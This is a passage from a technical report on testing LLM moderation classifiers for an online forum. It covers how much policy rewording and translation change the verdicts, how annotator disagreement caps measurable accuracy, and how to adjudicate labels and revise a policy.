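Three kinds of rewrite kept the meaning. One changed the sentence structure, one replaced words with synonyms, and one moved exceptions to the front. Three people checked whether each rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold. The team replaced any rewrite that failed. These are the results as percentages of verdicts, with between 200 and 500 cases per model:

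| Model | Jitter | Extra: structure | Extra: synonyms | Extra: exceptions moved | Jitter plus average extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 5.5 |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were random, but without the reruns it would look very sensitive to wording. Gemini's figures exclude many replies that the software couldn't parse. Counting those as flips would raise its average extra flip rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

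Moving exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. In one example, a ban on sharing private information "without verified authorization" becomes two sentences, the first of which permits sharing with authorization. The test measured changes in decisions, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which position is better. The forum still has a reason to test any edit that moves an exception, even if every word stays the same.

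Even the checked rewrites may not mean exactly the same as the originals. One replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent". A court could authorise the release of someone's data without that person's consent, so a careful reader might reach a different verdict.

A flip can also correct a mistake. In one case, an agent rightly refused an illegal request, but the judge labeled the refusal unsafe every time it was given the original policy. After the exception was moved, the judge labeled the refusal safe.

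The results also depend on the policy and on when the test is run. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest extra flip rate of the four small models under the main policy (1.1%) but the largest under a second policy (6.1%). When the team repeated the main test later, Gemini's jitter had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%, possibly because Google had updated the model. The forum should therefore measure the flip rate for its own prompt instead of relying on a published one, and measure it again when its supplier changes the model.

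Weng and colleagues also report "unreasonable" flips, which occur when a rewrite keeps the meaning and the human labels leave no doubt about the case. These made up 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's flips, and for this reason alone its overall score fell to 0.54 out of 1. But the count includes random changes. Three of the five rewrites in the analysis kept the meaning, and half of the cases in the main sample were clear, so flips scattered at random would be "unreasonable" about 30% of the time:

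3/5 × 1/2 = 0.30

Sol's 31% is therefore no evidence that the wording affected it.

### Strict and lenient wording

A good classifier should ignore a swapped synonym but respond to a stricter rule. To test this, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version of the whole policy. The strict version treated sharing a user's data as unsafe unless the user had explicitly authorised that exact recipient. The lenient version treated it as unsafe only if the user clearly hadn't authorised it or the sharing did significant harm. Each version also told the judge which way to lean when in doubt.

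Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of each model's verdicts on 200 cases. Of the 516 changes across the five models, 515 went from unsafe to safe. No cosmetic rewrite added much more than 10% to any model's flips. These results contradict Weng and colleagues' own conclusion that the judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones.

A model given a more lenient policy can change its verdicts in the right direction but change too many or too few. In half of the main sample from this dataset, human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard. If the 200 cases had the same mix, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek changed 141 and Claude Haiku changed 64. The comparison is rough because the human standards weren't identical to the two policies, but it suggests that two models can apply the same relaxation very differently.

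Smaller changes of tone had much less effect. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" produced between −2.5% and 6.1% extra flips, about the same as a change of synonyms. If the forum wants to be more lenient, it should say what it now allows instead of choosing a gentler verb. Order can matter too, as three of the four small models leaned towards "safe" when the policy described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour.

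Adding a version number and review notes to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". These figures are not adjusted for jitter. The forum's software can store the version number and notes outside the prompt.

### Formats and languages

Bulleted text did best in the Spotify experiment, but formatting a policy like computer code may reduce accuracy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a filter that stops confidential data from reaching AI coding tools, compared prose and JSON versions of the same policy on 927 test prompts. The prose version was 96.8% accurate and the JSON version 90.7%.

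The accuracy gap is hard to interpret. The JSON version caught fewer violations than the prose version (92.7% against 96.5%), but it also raised fewer false alarms (1.3% against 3.0%). Those rates alone would make the JSON version about 96% accurate, so most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps replies that the software couldn't read. Headings and bullets are a sensible default. The forum has no good reason to convert its rules to JSON, even though it asks for the answer in JSON.

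There is less evidence on how the policy's language affects decisions. Weng and colleagues used only English policies. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai study of AI for humanitarian work, set out to test whether a policy in Farsi produces different decisions than one in English. The summary on Mozilla.ai's *Technical Content* page reports scoring gaps and inconsistency between English and Farsi responses under identical policies, but that result concerns the language of the content rather than the policy.

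Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, also varied the input. They tested 19 guards, models that check each action of an AI agent before it happens. They translated the user's request and kept everything else the same, including the action and the guard's English prompt. As a control, they made tiny changes to the spaces in the request and subtracted the flips that these caused. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation added these flips on average:

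| Language of the request | Extra flips |
|---|---|
| French | 1.5% |
| German | 2.1% |
| Turkish | 3.1% |
| Swahili | 4.2% |
| Amharic | 4.4% |

Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it. Some cases were far more extreme than the average. After one request was translated into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps, up from 12%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, but it also did so when the researchers withheld the request. It was stable because it wasn't using the text that changed. The forum should therefore pair any test of rewording with the reversed and widened policies described earlier, which show whether the model uses the policy at all.

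Members can also reword their posts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested fixed-taxonomy classifiers on paraphrased content. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 changed its decision on 0.25% of the texts it had confidently labeled safe and 83.33% of those near its threshold. Changes near a threshold are unsurprising, and a figure like 83.33% suggests a very small group, such as five texts out of six.

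### Do reasoning and larger models help?

In the *LPG* test of rule order, Qwen3-4B's verdicts changed less often when the model wrote out its reasoning. *LPG* doesn't report how often the verdicts changed when the order stayed the same, so some of the remaining changes may be random.

Larger models were usually less sensitive to wording, but a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model flipped more decisions than a 4-billion-parameter one. GPT-5.6 Sol had no extra flips, and translating requests barely affected Claude Sonnet 5, even with its reasoning turned off. None of these tests included gpt-oss-safeguard. Gemma 4's labels on ModerationBench hardly changed with the level of policy detail, but that experiment added information as well as changing the wording.

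A model can be inconsistent even when rewording has little effect on its verdicts. Jitter and extra flips together accounted for changes in 5.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts, compared with 4.3% for the smaller Claude Haiku. Lu and colleagues cite different answers to identical prompts as a weakness of moderation by prompt, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Random changes partly cancel out if the forum runs the model three times and takes the majority label. If a post gets a 1 on 80% of runs, two single runs will disagree 32% of the time, but two majority votes will disagree only about 19% of the time, at three times the compute. Voting can't remove a bias that comes from the wording, because every run reads the same words. To reduce that bias, the forum would have to vote across several paraphrases.

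Voting across different models might also help. In Weng and colleagues' tests, fewer than 20% of the items that flipped for either model in a pair flipped for both.

### Measuring the forum's own flip rate

The paraphrases that helped the moderators find unclear clauses can also measure how much the wording matters:

1. Keep the model version and settings fixed. Collect about 480 posts, including plenty of borderline ones.
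2. Write five versions of the policy, each with one kind of change: synonyms, sentence structure, layout, the position of exceptions, and a single extra space as a control.
3. Ask two moderators to check that every version has the same conditions, exceptions, thresholds and defaults. Discard any version they disagree about.
4. Run the original three times and each new version once, which takes 3,840 calls.
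5. Compare the flips between identical runs with the flips after rewording, separately for each category and direction.
6. Rerun the posts that flipped under both wordings, then have a moderator read them without seeing the labels.

The number of posts comes from Weng and colleagues' calculation that, with 5% jitter, a test needs about 185 items to have a good chance of detecting 5 points of extra flips, and about 477 to detect 3 points.

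Suppose the forum gets these results for the version with the exception moved:

| Kind of post | Posts | Changed between identical runs | Changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Requested promotions | 100 | 3 | 4 |
| Unprompted promotions | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Marketplace advertisements | 80 | 4 | 12 |
| All | 480 | 10 | 20 |

Overall, rewording raises the flip rate only from 2.1% to 4.2%. But for marketplace advertisements it rises from 5% to 15%, which suggests that the exception is the cause. The groups are small, so the moderators should run a significance test before treating this difference as real.

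The moderators can decide what to do next by reading the flipped posts. If the paraphrase changed the meaning, they should correct it and repeat the run. If they disagree about the post themselves, the clause needs revising. If they agree on the label and only one wording produces it, they can adopt that wording, provided it also does better on posts they haven't used yet. If they picked the best of five versions on the same 480 posts, part of its lead would be due to luck.

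### What a flip means for the person who posted

An overall flip rate can understate the problem for the people it affects. Suppose the forum gets 1,000 posts a day, each of two wordings flags 20, and the flip rate is 1%. Ten labels then differ, so both wordings flag the same 15 posts, and each flags five that the other allows. Of the 25 posts that at least one wording would hide, ten depend on which wording the moderators chose.

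A seller whose post is among those ten has a reasonable complaint. Her post would have stayed up if the exception came one line later in the policy, and she couldn't have known that when she wrote it. The classifier's label is therefore a poor reason to punish her until someone has read the post. She may still have broken the rules, because the version of the policy that allows her post may be the one that gives the wrong label.

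A classifier can be unfair because it is random or because it is sensitive to wording. If it is random, two members can post the same advertisement on the same day and get different labels. A stable classifier that is sensitive to wording would give both the same label, but that label may change next month after an edit to the prompt that nobody announced because it wasn't supposed to affect decisions. Storing the exact prompt with each decision would let a moderator discover the change on appeal.

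The burden may also fall on some groups more than others. Palla and colleagues recommend checking whether a prompt's wording creates disparities between demographic groups, but they didn't measure this. The translation results suggest a risk for services with members who write in less common languages. Nemotron 3.5 30B, a general-purpose NVIDIA model, wrongly blocked 5 percentage points more of the harmless actions when the request was in Amharic than when it was in English. ShieldAgent, another guard, had fewer false alarms after translation, so a service has to measure the direction of the errors as well as the number of flips.

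On appeal, running the same prompt again mostly tests for randomness. The forum can learn more by running two or three paraphrases, but even if they all agree, the model may be making the same mistake each time, so a moderator should still read the post. Before any appeal, the forum could run a paraphrase on every post it is about to hide and send the disagreements to a moderator. In the example above, that means 20 extra calls a day and five posts to read. It would catch the five posts that only the current wording flags, but miss the five that only the paraphrase would flag, because the forum doesn't recheck posts that the current wording allows.

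## Annotator disagreement and the limit on measured accuracy

When the moderators read the posts that flipped, they will sometimes disagree about the right label, and this affects every accuracy figure they calculate. A score of 92% means that the classifier matched 92% of the test labels. If another moderator would have labelled some of the test posts differently, nobody should expect a perfect score.

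### The highest expected score

Let p be the share of qualified annotators who would call a post violating, where "qualified" means that the forum trusts them to apply the policy. Suppose the test label comes from one of them at random. If p is 0.6, a classifier that answers 1 matches the label 60% of the time, and one that answers 0 matches it 40% of the time. The classifier can't know who wrote the label, so its best strategy is to give the more common answer. Averaged over all posts, this gives:

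best expected accuracy = mean of max(p, 1 − p)

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) states this limit in terms of error. The lowest possible error rate is the mean of min(p, 1 − p).

Two random annotators agree if both call the post violating, which has probability p², or if both allow it, which has probability (1 − p)²:

expected agreement = mean of p² + (1 − p)²

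Take a test set in which the annotators are unanimous on four posts out of five:

| Posts | Share | p | Best classifier matches the label | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violations | 40% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Clearly allowed | 40% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Contested | 20% | 0.6 | 60% | 52% |
| All | 100% | – | 92% | 90.4% |

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

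kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each annotator labels 52% of these posts as violating. Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 50.1% of the time (0.52² + 0.48²), so kappa is about 0.81.

A forum can raise the limit by having three annotators vote on each post's label. At least two of the three will call a contested post violating 64.8% of the time, so the limit rises to about 93%. With hundreds of voters per post, the limit would approach 100%, although four in ten annotators would still disagree with the official label on any given contested post.

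*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured how much annotator disagreement is hidden when labels are aggregated by vote. On a well-known dataset of toxic comments, models reportedly reach an AUC of 0.95 against aggregated labels. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random violating item above a random allowed one.) But even a classifier that reproduced every aggregated label would score only 0.73 against the annotators' individual opinions, after adjusting for an estimate of how often annotators contradict themselves. Scoring object recognition models the same way changed their results little.

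The limit drops further when an item counts as correct only if all its labels are right. In a test like OpenAI's multi-policy one, an item with ten independent labels, each with a limit of 98%, would have an overall limit of about 82%.

### Why a classifier can beat inter-annotator agreement

A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so inter-annotator agreement is not a ceiling on a model's performance, though researchers often call it one. In the example above, the best classifier matches a random annotator 92% of the time, while two annotators match each other only 90.4% of the time, because the classifier always takes the majority view and an individual annotator sometimes doesn't.

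This holds for any mix of posts. The agreement on a post, p² + (1 − p)², is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The gap is widest when p is 0.75. Two annotators then agree 62.5% of the time, and the best classifier matches one of them 75% of the time.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim with simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number attached to each item. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on their labels predicted the test labels. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while their F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and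 0.16. The formulas above give kappas of 0.35 and 0.17 for this setup, so the model had almost reached the limit.

A second experiment varied how consistent the annotators were, how much stricter one was than the other, whether the model lacked a fact that they used, and whether its answers were random or fixed. The model had the higher F1 in 46 of the 54 combinations. A larger difference in strictness increased its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. In all eight combinations where the model lost, it lacked the fact that the annotators used.

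Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems with scores above inter-annotator agreement. But Richie and colleagues' simulated model learned from the annotators' labels, whereas a policy-reading classifier is given only the policy and the post. It can score above the moderators' agreement only if it usually interprets the policy as most of them do.

The limit itself is different, because no strategy can match a random label more often than the more common answer does. If the forum's classifier scores above it, there are a few possible explanations:

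- The result is luck. On 500 posts with the mix above, a perfect strategy would usually score between 90% and 94%.
- The estimate of p is wrong.
- The model has seen the test labels, or someone has tuned the prompt on them.
- The labels don't come from random annotators. If one consistent moderator labelled everything, the prompt's author could write her habits into the policy and match her nearly every time.

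### Estimating the limit

The forum can't observe p directly. If it asks three moderators about each post and treats their votes as the true shares, it will overestimate the limit. All three will agree on 28% of the contested posts by chance, and those posts will look clear. In the example, the estimated limit would average 95.2% instead of 92%.

Estimates of the accuracy limit can also be too low. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports an estimated minimum error higher than the error an image classifier achieved. The formula needs the true label shares, and the available ones were distorted.

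Two labels per post are enough to estimate the agreement, A, and this gives a range for the limit:

A ≤ best expected accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The limit on measured accuracy is at the lower end of its range if annotators split evenly on every contested post, and at the upper end if every post is equally contested. An agreement of 90.4% gives a range of 90.4% to 94.9%. If the classifier already scores 91%, it can gain at most 3.9 points, but the moderators can't tell how much of that gain is possible.

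### Rare violations

Most services have far fewer violations than the example. Suppose all annotators call 2% of posts violating, 60% of them call another 4% violating, and everyone allows the rest:

| | Common violations | Rare violations |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 90.4% | 98.1% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of flagging nothing | 48% | 95.6% |
| Best accuracy | 92% | 98.4% |
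| F1 between two annotators | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Best F1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Accuracy can reach 98.4%, but that is less than three points better than flagging nothing. To get the best F1, the classifier has to flag both the clear violations and the contested posts, 6% of the total. It then catches every post with a violating label, but only 73% of its flags match the labels:

F1 = 2 × 0.733 × 1 / (0.733 + 1) ≈ 0.85

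An F1 of 0.85 would therefore be the highest possible score on this test set, but would leave room for improvement on the first one. In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) used simulation to estimate the highest score that a given level of annotator agreement allows. He concluded that a commonly used dataset of controversial topics was exhausted, so researchers would need more data to tell competing techniques apart.

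F1 can also rise when a classifier follows the minority of annotators. If only 45% of annotators called the contested 4% of posts violating, flagging those posts would lower accuracy from 98.2% to 97.8% but raise F1 from 0.69 to 0.78. A forum that chooses its prompt by F1 may therefore hide posts that most of its moderators would allow.

Kappa is hard to interpret when violations are rare. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) calls a kappa of 0.6 acceptable but recommends at least 0.8. The first test set meets the 0.8 threshold and the second does not, even though the annotators split 60–40 on the contested posts in both sets and agree on more posts in the second.

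Real studies show larger gaps. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had three people without training relabel texts from published studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The annotators agreed on more than 85% of those labels, yet Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45. (Alpha is a relative of kappa that works for any number of annotators.)

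With only 100 texts, a single label can change kappa substantially. Suppose two moderators flag the same three posts, and each also flags one that the other allows. Their kappa is 0.74. If one of them changes her mind about one of those three, it drops to 0.56. The forum should therefore publish the number of violations and the raw agreement alongside any kappa.

### Four kinds of disagreement

None of these figures shows why annotators disagree. Four common reasons look identical in a table of labels:

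| Reason | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | A tired moderator misses a shop link in a long post. | She corrects herself when she reads it again. |
| Different readings | "That's certainly one way to finish a sleeve" could be a joke or an insult. | The moderators describe the post's meaning differently. |
| Missing context | "Nice work, genius" appears without the thread, and its author may be teasing an old friend. | They agree after reading the thread. |
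| Differing values | "Only lazy people knit with acrylic." | They agree on what it means but not on whether the forum should tolerate it. |

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, describes an earlier classification with nearly the same four causes. It reports that subjectivity was the main cause in offensive language.

Careless labelling errors lower a classifier's measured accuracy without making the right answer uncertain. If two moderators each mislabel 10% of posts by accident, they will agree on 82% of posts, and a classifier that is always right will score 90% against either one. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes a related argument formally, treating accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. Fixing this problem requires more careful labelling rather than a rewritten policy.

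It can be hard to distinguish a different reading of a comment from a mistake. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers labelled the implied meaning of nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, with the surrounding thread in view. Their apparent disagreements were often defensible alternative interpretations. A policy can set a rule for ambiguous jokes, even though it can't make them clear. For example, it can allow posts that have a plausible harmless reading, though some moderators will still disagree about what is plausible.

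When annotators lack the context they need, the software should be changed. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which annotators can't judge without knowing who wrote it.

When moderators disagree because their values differ, the policy's owners should decide. If the owners ban calling members lazy, moderators can apply that rule consistently whether or not they like it.

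The forum can make these causes easier to separate by having moderators record which guideline they applied along with the label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. If two moderators both cite R1 but give different labels, they disagree about how R1 applies to the post. If one cites R1 and the other cites the exception for requested promotions, they know which two passages to compare.

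### Guidelines that prescribe one view

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation. In prescriptive annotation, people apply one view set out in the guidelines, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, as they would in a survey, so disagreement can be part of the result.

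A classifier's golden set is prescriptive because it tests whether the model applies the forum's policy. A descriptive survey of which jokes members find hurtful can help the moderators decide what the policy should be, but its majority answer isn't a test label for the current policy.

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

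| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators. Rare labels can't explain the difference, since each group called about 17% to 20% of the posts hateful, judging by the published figures. Giving annotators a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their personal opinions. Annotators who received the definition also disagreed with one another about much the same posts as those who gave their opinions, so they probably filled the gaps in the definition with their own views.

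The range formula puts a classifier's best expected accuracy against a random annotator between 73% and 84% with the short definition, and between 94% and 97% with detailed guidelines. Much of the apparent limit with the short definition therefore came from the instructions.

Gordon and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement on such tasks probably can't be reduced, because people dispute what counts as harassment. The two findings are compatible because detailed guidelines can get people to apply the same standard without persuading them that it is right. For example, members who think the acrylic comment is harmless will still think so after the moderators remove it.

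One official answer is enough when the forum needs to treat everyone alike and says whose decision it is. That answer hides a disagreement when the forum presents it as the members' view, or when the policy's owners never heard from the people the policy affects. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one view risks ignoring marginalised people if they have no part in the choice.

Some policies may never produce high agreement. Chakrabarti and colleagues set a minimum F1 of 0.9 between human raters for a policy that CoPE can learn from, but they concede that highly subjective categories may fall short. The rare-violation example above, with an F1 of 0.78, would miss that minimum even though annotators dispute only one post in 25.

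### Agreement before and after a rewrite

No platform seems to have published how much its moderators agreed before and after it rewrote a policy. The experiment with Twitter posts is the closest substitute, because it used the same posts throughout and assigned the guidelines at random. Other projects report how agreement changed over successive versions of their guidelines, with mixed results.

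In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), three annotators looked for arguments that leave something unstated, and the team revised the guidelines between sets of texts. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.018 on the first set to 0.454 on the third, most sharply after the guidelines narrowed the range of topics that counted, then fell to 0.310 on the fourth. The team attributed the drop to one annotator whose work was inconsistent, especially towards the end of each set. That explanation may be incomplete, because on that fourth set the same annotator agreed with one of the others at a kappa of 0.746.

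Rewriting guidelines can correct what annotators agree on without making them agree more often. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), annotators marked the outcomes reported in clinical trials, and their average kappa was 0.748 under the first version of the guidelines and 0.738 under the second. They applied the second version to abstracts from a different collection, so the rewrite may have helped with harder texts or made no difference. The team still considered the changes crucial.

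Agreement can also rise when the policy hasn't changed. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) asked annotators to revise their own or each other's answers, and on one task alpha rose from 0.685 to 0.731 on the second pass. If the forum's moderators label 100 posts, rewrite the policy and label the same posts again, they could easily credit the new wording for a rise of this size. They could avoid this problem by giving the old policy to half of a fresh group of annotators and the new policy to the other half.

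### Disputes between Reddit moderators

Moderators on real services often disagree, though the rate is hard to measure. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines five years of public logs from 24 Reddit communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions.

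Alipour and colleagues report that one case in seven was disputed, based on a figure of 13.5% of decisions. Each disputed case involves at least two decisions, so if the count really is of decisions, the share of individual comments in dispute would be lower, at most about 8%.

Neither figure measures how often two independent moderators would disagree, because most comments had only one recorded decision (the average was about 1.15). Gordon and colleagues cite a study of one popular subreddit that compared two moderators' decisions on the same comments. The moderators' kappa was 0.46, and they disagreed on 29% of the removed posts.

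Many disputes in the logs began with a crude filter. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a ban on transgender topics. Alipour and colleagues report that bots took part in 46% of the disputed activity, but also that 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the logs don't establish how much of the dispute was between people.

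The stated reasons are more informative, although only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had usable ones. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Formatting rules accounted for almost 11% of undisputed cases. Moderators can see a comment's length, but to recognise trolling they have to infer what the commenter intended.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the moderator who reversed it had on average 51 days more experience. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But they count the last decision as the right one, so the data would look the same if senior moderators simply had the final say.

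They also tested six language models on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed. The models saw the subreddit's description and rules and the comment, and had to approve or remove it. These are the results for the best one, Llama 70B. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "approve" and "remove", and guessing would score about 0.5:

| Kind of case | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 |
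| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.51 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | 0.51 |

The model did no better than guessing on cases where humans disagreed, but it also did badly on undisputed cases, which suggests that disagreement wasn't its main difficulty. It didn't have the thread as input, and almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had acted on the whole thread. The logs also end in November 2022 and come mostly from political or controversial communities that chose to publish them, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would perform in a less controversial community, such as a knitting forum.

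### Adjudication

Adjudication means settling a disagreement to produce one official label. It suits a golden set because the policy's owners have to decide what they want the classifier to do. A classifier can in theory match every label if the owners decide by a principle and add it to the policy, but it has to guess the label if they just pick an answer.

The official labels can make a task look more settled than it was. Suppose two of the forum's moderators label 1,000 posts. Both flag the same 20, and each flags another 10 that the other allows. They agree on 98% of the posts, but the F1 between their labels is only:

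2 × 20 / (2 × 20 + 20) ≈ 0.67

Once a third moderator has settled the 20 disputes, every post has a single official label, and the labels no longer show the disagreement. A classifier with an F1 of 0.65 against those labels looks poor next to a perfect 1, although the moderators matched each other hardly any better. A published kappa may not show the disagreement either. Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813 for ModerationBench, but it covers all four subsets, two of which had a much higher rate of violations than the random posts. It therefore doesn't show how closely the annotators agreed on the random posts, where the best model's F1 was 0.60.

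*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) criticises attempts to minimise disagreement as a gross oversimplification that probably conceals the complexity of the task. The forum can meet much of this objection by keeping the original labels for its policy's golden set. Each moderator should label the post alone before any discussion, so that a confident colleague can't persuade the others to change their answers before they are recorded. The forum can then store the first labels, the final label, the reason for it and the name of whoever decided.

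### Soft labels and contested posts

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, such as 0.6 for a violation, instead of a single verdict. The forum can use soft labels to test a classifier that returns a probability. For a post labeled 0.6, a score of 0.65 would be nearly right, and a score of 0.99 would be too confident.

Reliable soft labels need many annotators. With 20 annotators, a true share of 0.6 will usually be measured as somewhere between about 0.4 and 0.8. The forum also has to decide whether to hide the post. Gordon and colleagues point out that a model could reproduce the shares perfectly and still lead to decisions that many people reject. Soft labels are better for finding posts where a decision will be unpopular than for making the decision.

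A simpler use of the same information is to report contested posts separately. Suppose two classifiers each label 445 of 500 posts correctly. The posts have the same mix as in the first example, and each test label comes from one random moderator:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 clear posts | 390 right | 365 right |
| 100 contested posts | 55 right | 80 right |
| All 500 posts | 89% | 89% |

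Classifier A is the better choice. It made 10 mistakes that every moderator would recognise, while B made 35. B's result on the contested posts is also suspicious, because the best possible strategy would match only about 60 of those labels and almost never reach 80. The moderators should check whether any of the posts were in B's prompt or training data.

Leaving contested posts out of the test would hide both the disagreement and this warning. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that labels with low agreement aren't random and still help train classifiers of offensive language. It advises against deleting such items or settling them at random. But with only three moderators per post, some contested posts will end up in the unanimous group by chance, so a few of A's 10 mistakes might prove defensible if the forum asked more people.

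## Testing and revising a policy

Once the moderators have agreed on official labels, the knitting forum has a golden set and can test every change to its prompt against it:

1. Collect posts and label them under the current policy without looking at the model's answers.
2. Run the prompt on all of them.
3. Read every post where the model's label differs from the official one.
4. Decide whether the policy text, the official label, missing context or the model caused the error.
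5. Change one thing.
6. Run the whole set again, and count new errors as well as fixed ones.

OpenAI's 2023 procedure for GPT-4 is an early form of this cycle, but it treats mismatches mainly as a sign of ambiguous wording and ends when the experts are satisfied. *PolicyGuard*, the filter for confidential data, runs on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and has a firmer stopping rule. The team stops editing when two consecutive rounds each add less than 1% to the share of sensitive messages caught, then freezes the policy and tests it once on messages they haven't used.

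### Finding the cause of an error

Each of the four causes needs a different repair, and only one of them is an edit to the policy:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Careful readers can defend either label from the text. | the clause |
| Official label | The model's label follows the policy and the official one doesn't. | the label |
| Missing context | The moderators used the thread or profile, which the model didn't get. | the input |
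| Model | The text is clear and the input complete, but the label is still wrong. | the examples, reasoning effort or model |

Palla and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether a bad outcome comes from the policy's language, the model's interpretation or both. If a different company's model makes the same mistake when given the same prompt, the policy's text or the label is more likely to be the cause.

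PolicyGuard's final test produced 30 errors in 927 messages, and the published descriptions suggest several causes. The classifier blocked seven harmless questions like "how to rotate API keys". No rule prohibits them, so the model probably caused these errors. It also blocked five pieces of clearly labelled test data. The policy conflicts with itself here, because one line blocks test passwords in a realistic format and another allows obviously made-up values. The classifier allowed five messages officially labelled "block", such as "use the prod key from vault". That message contains no key, so the label may be wrong.

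Changing one thing at a time matters because a fix can cause new errors. The PolicyGuard team describes adding a rule about Korean confidentiality markers as its most effective edit, but three of the 17 false alarms in the final test came from Korean words that sound like those markers. If the team had made several edits before retesting, it couldn't have traced such errors to one of them.

### IBM's method for amending a policy

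Researchers at IBM are trying to make the diagnosis more systematic. In *Customising safety policies of gpt-oss-safeguard*, Gajcin describes a process in which a person adds conditions, definitions or examples to an initial policy. The stated goal is to remove guesswork from defining a policy.

A related method appears in Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*. It explains each of a classifier's decisions with reasons for and against. Suppose a classifier flags the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?":

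1. A separate language model suggests concepts that support each possible label, such as violent imagery for "harmful" and cooking for "harmless".
2. A statistical tool finds the words that most affected the decision, here "cut off" on one side and "fish" and "cooking" on the other.
3. Another model discards any concept that those words don't support.
4. The remaining concepts form a rule: harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context.

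The "despite" part shows the author what exception the policy may need. The method then merges similar rules into a summary of how the classifier behaves overall. The summary rules matched IBM's Granite Guardian's decisions on 71% to 98% of items, depending on the dataset. For Llama Guard, they matched only 57% of decisions on one dataset, and an older method did better on several. Moderators should therefore check an extracted rule before relying on it. The experiments also didn't test whether amending policies this way makes labels more accurate.

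### Sampling when violations are rare

A random sample shows how a classifier performs on ordinary posts, but it contains few violations. If 2% of the forum's posts break a rule, 500 random posts will include about 10 violations. A classifier that catches 8 of them could have a true recall from about 44% to 97%.

The moderators can find more violations for the same effort by sampling separately from posts that the current classifier flags and posts that it doesn't. Suppose they label 500 of the 30,000 posts from one month:

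| Group | Posts | Labelled | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
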